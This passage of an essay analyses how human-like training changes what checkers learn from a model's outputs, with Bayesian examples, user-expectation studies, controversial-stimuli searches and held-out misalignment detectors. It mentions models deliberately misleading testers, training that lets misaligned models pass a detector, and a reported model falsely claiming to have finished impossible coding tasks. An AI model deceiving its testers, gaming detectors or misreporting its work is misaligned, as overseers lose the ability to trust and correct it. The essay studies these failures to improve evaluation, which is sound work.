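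Evidence from the same study suggests that later training mostly connects features the model already has. The model appeared to have learned about many separate kinds of harm from ordinary text, and training it to refuse dangerous requests seemed to link these to a more general feature for harmful requests. If this is typical, approval training would leave most earlier features in place, whether human-like or odd. Oh and Gobet cite another result consistent with human-like features coming mainly from learning from text. Among models trained only to predict text, larger ones agree steadily better with recordings of human brain activity, and instruction-trained versions do no better than plain versions of the same size.

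The traced examples are limited evidence. They were simple, and the researchers presented the medical case as a proof of concept. The researchers often had to push features far beyond their normal strength to change the model's answers, and they concluded that they had captured only part of the mechanism behind its refusals to guess. Carlsmith himself pointed out that researchers select which features to report. They name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and recognising what the texts have in common, which works well for preeclampsia. A feature that responded to something people have no concept for would be much harder to name and could easily go unreported.

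## What people checking a model lose and gain when its errors look human

Most people who have to decide whether to trust a model can't trace its features, so they read a sample of its outputs and look for anything odd. How much they learn from finding nothing odd depends on how likely a model with non-human features is to produce something odd in a sample of that size. Human-like regularization can change that likelihood without their knowing.

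### What a clean record is worth

Take a checker who thinks it equally likely that a network's features diverge from people's or match them. The checker reads 100 randomly chosen outputs and finds no alien error. Suppose a network with matching features never makes such errors, and a diverging network makes them at a rate $p$, independently on each input. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of divergence as

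$$P(\text{diverges} \mid \text{100 clean outputs}) = \frac{(1-p)^{100}}{(1-p)^{100} + 1}$$

The toy classifier of cats and dogs, which adds up evidence from shape and texture, gives two values for $p$. Its labels differed from people's on 14 percent of images before its human-like training and on 0.14 percent afterwards. Those rates include images on which the network is right and people are wrong, so the table also gives the rates for alien errors in the strict sense.

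| What the checker counts | Rate in a diverging network | Chance that 100 outputs are all clean | Probability of divergence after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any contradiction, before training | 14% | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Alien errors only, before training | 4.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Any contradiction, after training | 0.14% | 86.9% | 46.5% |
| Alien errors only, after training | 0.045% | 95.6% | 48.9% |

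Before human-like training, a hundred clean outputs almost rule out divergence. After it, they lower the checker's estimate of the probability of divergence only from 50 percent to about 46.5 percent, even though the network gives texture about as much weight as before. A checker who still reads clean outputs as they did with older models will be almost certain that the model doesn't diverge, when the probability of that is only about 53.5 percent.

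*Calibrating alignment evals*, a forum post about tests of whether a model shares its developers' aims, likewise warns that a 97 percent pass rate means something very different if the test's sensitivity is 60 percent rather than 99 percent.

The formula also assumes that the 100 outputs come from a random sample of the inputs the network will receive. If those inputs are all clear photographs, the trained network in the toy model produces no contradictions on them, whatever its features are, and the checker would learn nothing about those features even from a million outputs.

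Someone who thinks that human-like training changes a model's features can accept this arithmetic and still feel reassured. Suppose the training makes features match human ones in half of the networks that would otherwise diverge. The probability of divergence then falls from 50 to 25 percent before anyone reads an output, and 100 clean outputs lower it only to about 22.5 percent. Nearly all of the reassurance comes from the belief about what the training did, and that belief needs its own evidence, such as the finding that people recognise the metamers of adversarially trained networks more easily.

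### Learning from what does not happen

Joe Carlsmith's rule is to count sensible behaviour as well as odd behaviour. In his December 2025 talk, he applied it to Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. By that rule, anyone who became more worried because of Sydney's strange behaviour should become less worried when later chatbots don't behave like that.

If seeing an odd output would raise the probability of divergence, then not seeing one has to lower it, but the two changes need not be the same size. Suppose a checker of the toy model after training starts out thinking divergence is 50 percent likely. The checker has a 6.5 percent chance of finding at least one contradiction in 100 outputs, which would raise that probability to 100 percent, and a 93.5 percent chance of finding none, which would lower it to 46.5 percent. Weighted by their chances, these two results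 average out to the original 50 percent. A person can therefore consistently be very alarmed by one bizarre output and only slightly reassured by a hundred ordinary ones.

Regularization weakens Carlsmith's point when developers have trained against the behaviour whose absence is supposed to be comforting. After Sydney, companies had an obvious commercial reason to train such behaviour away, so later chatbots would probably seem less strange whether or not their insides had changed much. The point keeps its full force for behaviour that nobody trained against, and another of Carlsmith's examples may be of this kind. If models really had alien motives, he would have expected some of them by then to reason openly that they did not want what people want and should therefore take over, and he had not seen that. Whether its absence is good evidence depends on whether any developer has penalised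 models for writing such reasoning down.

He also accepts that if a model deliberately misled its testers, it would ruin this kind of evidence, so he thinks developers have to rule out such deception by some other method first.

### Strange but good enough

Carlsmith also questions how much the remaining difference matters. He thinks image classifiers may be fine for most purposes even if they are alien in some sense, because they cope decently with inputs somewhat unlike their training data. He argues that an alien model is not necessarily dangerous, and that to show it is, one has to show that it will be strange on the inputs that matter and that this strangeness will do serious harm.

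The toy model supports his view for ordinary use. Out of a million images, the trained network mislabels about 100,000, and only about 450 of those are mistakes that people would not make. Work to reduce wrong labels is therefore better directed at the other 99,500 or so.

A member of Carlsmith's audience raised the best objection to this view. A classifier that labels whatever pictures it is given does only what it learned, but a system that searches many options for the highest-scoring one may go straight to the inputs on which its learned judgment is odd. Carlsmith agreed this was a good place to look for trouble. He noted that a chatbot asked for the "maximally cat picture" draws a cat, but thought harder searching might turn up problems. He hoped safe behaviour could work like a rule against certain actions, which a model applies to whatever comes up, so that nothing pushes it towards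 extreme cases.

So a contradiction rate of 0.14 percent is much less reassuring to someone who expects attackers than to someone sorting holiday photographs, because attackers don't choose inputs at random. The checker can't distinguish the two situations by looking at 100 outputs, or even 10,000.

### The case for mistakes people understand

There is a serious argument that developers should want errors to look human. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, start from the systems societies have built to catch human error. Casinos rotate dealers because people make more mistakes after doing the same task for too long, and hospital staff count instruments before they close a patient up. Such checks work because people's mistakes follow patterns. They happen at the edges of what someone knows, cluster, become more common with tiredness, and often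 come with an admission of ignorance.

Schneier and Sanders say that the language models of the time made mistakes differently from people. The models' errors were spread fairly evenly over subjects, and the models were as confident when wrong as when right. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. They see two possible responses, making the models' mistakes more human or building new checks for the mistakes models do make. For the first, they suggest adapting reinforcement learning from human feedback to penalise a model more for less intelligible mistakes. All the existing systems for correcting human mistakes could then apply to its output.

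An invented example shows how much a checker could gain when mistakes cluster. A model answers 200 questions, ten on each of 20 topics, and gets ten wrong. If all ten mistakes are on one topic, a checker who reads one answer per topic is sure to find one, and can find the rest by reading the other nine answers on that topic, for a total of 29 readings. If the mistakes are scattered at random, 29 readings will catch between one and two on average.

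The gain comes from the clustering, though, and a penalty on unintelligible mistakes applies to one answer at a time. It might replace the goat-eating cabbage with a plausible slip but leave the mistakes as scattered as before. The checker would lose the obvious mistakes and still couldn't use one mistake to find the next. This seems to be roughly what happened with the models that Zhou and colleagues tested. The models' wrong sums looked like ordinary slips, but no person would have shown the same pattern of successes and failures.

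Besides making models' errors more human-like, Schneier and Sanders suggest confining models to decisions that suit their abilities. They also point out that developers can ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers, which would exhaust a person's patience. They think some of the strangeness of models' errors is exaggerated, because small changes in wording alter people's answers to opinion polls too.

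### How people predict a model from its mistakes

The argument for human-like errors assumes that people are good at predicting from a few answers where a model will fail, as long as it fails as a person would. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make these predictions. They asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 standard test tasks.

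For most random pairs of questions, people did not change what they expected of the model. When they did, the changes were fairly regular, so a small language model trained on the judgments could predict from the text which pairs would cause them. It scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.60 for a prediction based only on whether the previous answer was right. The predicted chance that people would change their expectations averaged 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. People therefore have fewer occasions to revise what they expect of a model that makes fewer conspicuous mistakes.

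A more capable model can do worse in practice as a result. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model handle multivariable calculus will trust it with all mathematics. If the questions are split equally among the three areas, it gets two-thirds right. The user gives the weaker model only arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right.

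To measure this in real models, they scored the match between people's beliefs and a model's answers with

$$\ell_\alpha(y, b) = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, $b$ is the person's belief that it will answer correctly, and $\alpha$ is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. The person should use the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. If one wrong answer does as much harm as 99 right answers do good, that threshold is 99 percent. The table gives scores averaged over sampled question pairs and rescaled to between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

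| Model | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% | Threshold 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best match when the stakes were low and the worst when they were high. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But the effect at high stakes is small. At a 99 percent threshold, the score nearly equals the average disbelief in answers that turn out wrong, so people would have given GPT-4's wrong answers about 62 percent credence and Alpaca's about 61 percent. The beliefs were also predictions from the small model, not fresh judgments, and all of the models are now old. The table shows fairly firmly that people were poor at spotting wrong answers in advance for every model on the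 list.

MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* quotes a researcher who says developers should take these habits into account when they train models or update them with human feedback. That would be a less familiar kind of human-like regularization, since it would fit a model's failures to people's expectations. It comes closer to what Schneier and Sanders need than penalizing single odd answers would, because it concerns which questions a model fails.

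*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to go together, and that they keep expecting this even after evidence to the contrary. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) traces this bias to people projecting human ideas of difficulty onto machines. Raphaël Raux, who co-wrote that paper, told Jennifer Zaino in *New research highlights the psychology and policy of AI and algorithms* that people overreact both when AI succeeds at hard tasks and when it fails at easy ones. In a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice, answers that were less like a sensible human answer significantly reduced people's trust and their willingness to keep using it, compared with equally uninformative answers that were more like one. People turned away from a high-performing chatbot because its mistakes seemed unreasonable.

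Bizarre errors made people give up a useful tool, which would happen less if the errors were more human-like. But the same paper found that people were less likely to adopt an AI too readily when the researchers made it seem less human. If a developer removes the bizarre errors from a tool that deserves distrust, people will stop distrusting it.

A more recent experiment did not find this reaction to easy mistakes when it measured how much people would pay to use an AI tool. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans ten attempts by the tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid real money to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27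 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the failures had been on easy diagrams and 25 when they had been on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

The researchers had expected failures on easy tasks to do more harm. Those failures did lower people's ratings of how well AI would perform for them, and after five failures they also lowered bids among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. The researchers suggest that easy failures otherwise did no more harm because people may mind unpredictability more than strangeness. Failing on all the easy diagrams is as clear a pattern as failing on all the hard ones, and people can learn either. People know what a calculator can do, for example, though it is nothing like a person. If this is right, a developer could give checkers most of what Schneier and Sanders want by making errors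 easy to predict, or by publishing where a model fails, without making the errors look human. But Schneier and Sanders complain about errors with no visible pattern, which the experiment did not include and the researchers propose to test next.

### Mistakes that reviewers miss

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine plans to have AI agents do the research that is supposed to make later AI systems safe. Undetected mistakes in this research could be very harmful. Much of the research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They argue that people could end up with convincing but wrong safety assessments even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

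Two of their reasons bear on the argument about odd errors. First, they expect agents to make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers will have trouble spotting even when they would be easy to fix. For example, an agent might put a test for deceptive behaviour in a file whose name reveals what it tests, and so alert the model under test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer might not think to look for it. Second, they expect training on human feedback to leave behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch, since it rewards research that seems correct to people.

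The worry about unfamiliar mistakes supports Schneier and Sanders, who also think that strange errors slip past checks designed for human ones. The worry about human feedback counts against their remedy. The two worries are compatible because some alien errors are glaring, like a cabbage that eats goats, and others are inconspicuous, like the file name. A penalty that depends on human reviewers can only discourage the mistakes they notice, so it would remove the glaring errors, which would have warned reviewers to look harder, and leave the inconspicuous ones, including those that are alien. The best evidence that this happens is Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which training a model for human approval made checkers accept more of its wrong answers, though the model was right about as often as before.

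Bowkis and colleagues support their case with argument rather than experiment, and it is strongest for work that nobody can check afterwards. They acknowledge that many errors by current models are still fairly easy to catch, citing among other examples OpenAI's report that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29 percent of samples. When a task has a definite answer, a developer can reward correctness directly, so the pressure on a model to seem right mostly pushes it to give correct answers.

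They add that separate pieces of evidence may share a flaw, a problem that affects clean records in particular. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten studies all clear a model. Each would certainly clear a safe model and has an even chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe one. If the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand, ten independent studies would lower the probability that it is unsafe to about 0.1 percent. If there is a one in five chance that all ten rest on a mistaken assumption that makes them clear any model, the probability falls only to about 17 percent, and an eleventh study of the same kind would barely change it. Inspections of outputs share a flaw in this way whenever the same training has made the same errors rare in all the outputs inspected.

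### Inputs built to cause disagreement

A checker can look for the inputs a model is most likely to get wrong instead of relying on random samples. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) describes a way to do this without knowing the right answers in advance. The method is to search for an image that two networks classify differently. At least one of them must be wrong, and people's answers show which.

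They illustrate why this is necessary with a network that learns to tell pets from wild animals by the traces the camera leaves in the image, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. On typical photographs, its answers would look human.

The search begins with random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise a score. For networks $A$ and $B$ and two classes, such as the digits 7 and 3, the score for an image $x$ is

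$$\min\{\,p_A(7 \mid x),\; 1-p_A(3 \mid x),\; p_B(3 \mid x),\; 1-p_B(7 \mid x)\,\}$$

where $p_A(7 \mid x)$ is the probability that network $A$ assigns to a 7 being in the image. The score is high only if $A$ sees a 7 and no 3 while $B$ sees a 3 and no 7. If $A$ gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 3, and $B$ gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.3 to a 7, the score is 0.7. Golan and colleagues wanted at least 0.75.

One study compared nine networks on handwritten digits and seven on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. It asked 90 people to rate how likely it was that each digit or object was present in ordinary images and in hundreds of images made so that two networks would disagree. When both networks had been trained in the ordinary way, the images usually meant nothing to people, so both networks were wrong. Images made using adversarially trained networks contained recognisable traces of the digit or animal.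 The networks that best predicted people's ratings across all the images had learned something about what images look like as well as how to label them. None predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

On ordinary photographs alone, a network with ordinary training ranked as the most human-like. A checker who used only those photographs would have picked a network that was less human-like than others on the harder images.

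The method misses odd features that both networks share and use in the same way, because the networks will agree on the images where those features mislead them. Golan and colleagues note that an image can fool two networks alike. The method misses more of these features if every network in the comparison has had the same human-like training.

Like other tests, this one becomes less useful once developers train on it. If they add the disputed images to the training data with people's answers attached, the network will get those images right, and the old collection will no longer reveal errors. A new search against the retrained network may still find some, so the method stays useful longer than any fixed set of images. Each round of training also covers more unusual inputs, which in the toy model reduces the real influence of texture. But the searches produce images in a particular style,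 and a network can become resistant to images in that style. Golan and colleagues make a similar criticism of resistance to small pixel changes. A network can be highly resistant to such changes and still judge other images in ways clearly unlike people's.

### Measures held out of training

Another way to keep a test useful is to leave it out of the training penalty and run it only at the end. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a calculation for misaligned models, whose aims differ from their developers' aims, that can easily be applied to features. Out of 100 training ideas, 90 would produce a misaligned model and ten an aligned one. A test passes 90 percent of aligned models and fails 90 percent of misaligned ones, so nine of each pass. A developer who keeps trying ideas until a model passes will end up with an aligned model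 half the time.

Now suppose the developer adds a penalty to the loss for failing the test. The post assumes that a slight change of parameters would turn any misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes. Training will then probably make that change, so the finished model will pass, but the chance that it is aligned will still be 10 percent. The post acknowledges that this half of the argument is not strictly mathematical, because nobody can be sure how the penalty would affect training.

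The post compares this to giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French, where the test is translating one sentence. Someone who quietly asks passers-by to translate it will probably find a French speaker, but a poster announcing the test will attract people who have simply looked the sentence up.

Keeping the test out of training helps much less when the test is worse or each idea is less likely to work. If only one idea in 100 works and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, a developer who keeps the test out of training gets an aligned model about 2 percent of the time. A commenter added that the ideas may well succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one helps little. Another objected that training on a signal can raise the share of good models, so keeping it out isn't always best. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, likewise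 says that it is better to train on some measures and keep others out of training.

Some evidence supports the objection for human-like features. Adversarial training improved people's recognition of metamers, even though the training did not measure it, so a developer who had kept attacks only as a final test would have missed a real improvement. This suggests that developers could sensibly train on attacks and hold back metamers to test whether the features changed. Training on restyled photographs would fail that test, since it raised shape bias but had no detectable effect on metamers.

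A test becomes less reliable when developers learn from its results, but not when they only discard failed models and draw new ones at random, however often they do so. Real developers look at which ideas scored well and try more like them, so over many rounds they move towards models that pass, for whatever reason. The post acknowledges this but says it causes much less trouble in practice than training on the measure directly. A developer could check how far the tests have degraded by keeping several different measures, training against one, and seeing whether the others get worse at catching the problem where it remains.

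### A copy without the human-like training

Developers who make an ordinary network more human-like can also compare it with the original version. In the toy model, searching for inputs on which the two versions give different answers would mislead the checker. Their answers differ only on fairly clear images whose shape and texture conflict, and there the new version's answers match people's. On blurred images both versions follow texture, so they give the same answer, which differs from people's.

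The old network is more useful for working out what to suspect in the new one. Its odd answers are common enough for a checker to notice that they depend on texture, so the checker knows to test the new network on blurred outlines. With real image classifiers, a checker could attack the old version and see whether the same altered images still fool the new one.

Golan and colleagues tested something close to such a pair. Two of their CIFAR-10 networks had the same design, but one had an extra training objective that rewarded it for recognising what ordinary images look like. That network predicted people's judgments significantly better. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human-like training, because the extra objective did not involve human judgments and the network also adjusted each image before classifying it. Wen and colleagues made the comparison directly for language models.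 The later version's higher approval would have looked like progress if they had not had the earlier version to compare it with.

The copy doesn't change, but developers can use up its list of known errors. Once they have trained the new model on every odd error they found in the old one, the new model will pass all of those checks, and any feature that didn't cause one of those errors will remain. Developers also can't use the copy to find habits that the later training creates, such as writing programs that pass simple tests but are still wrong. With language models, the copy may never have been free of human-like training, because their training text increasingly includes the output of earlier chatbots that companies had already trained to please people.
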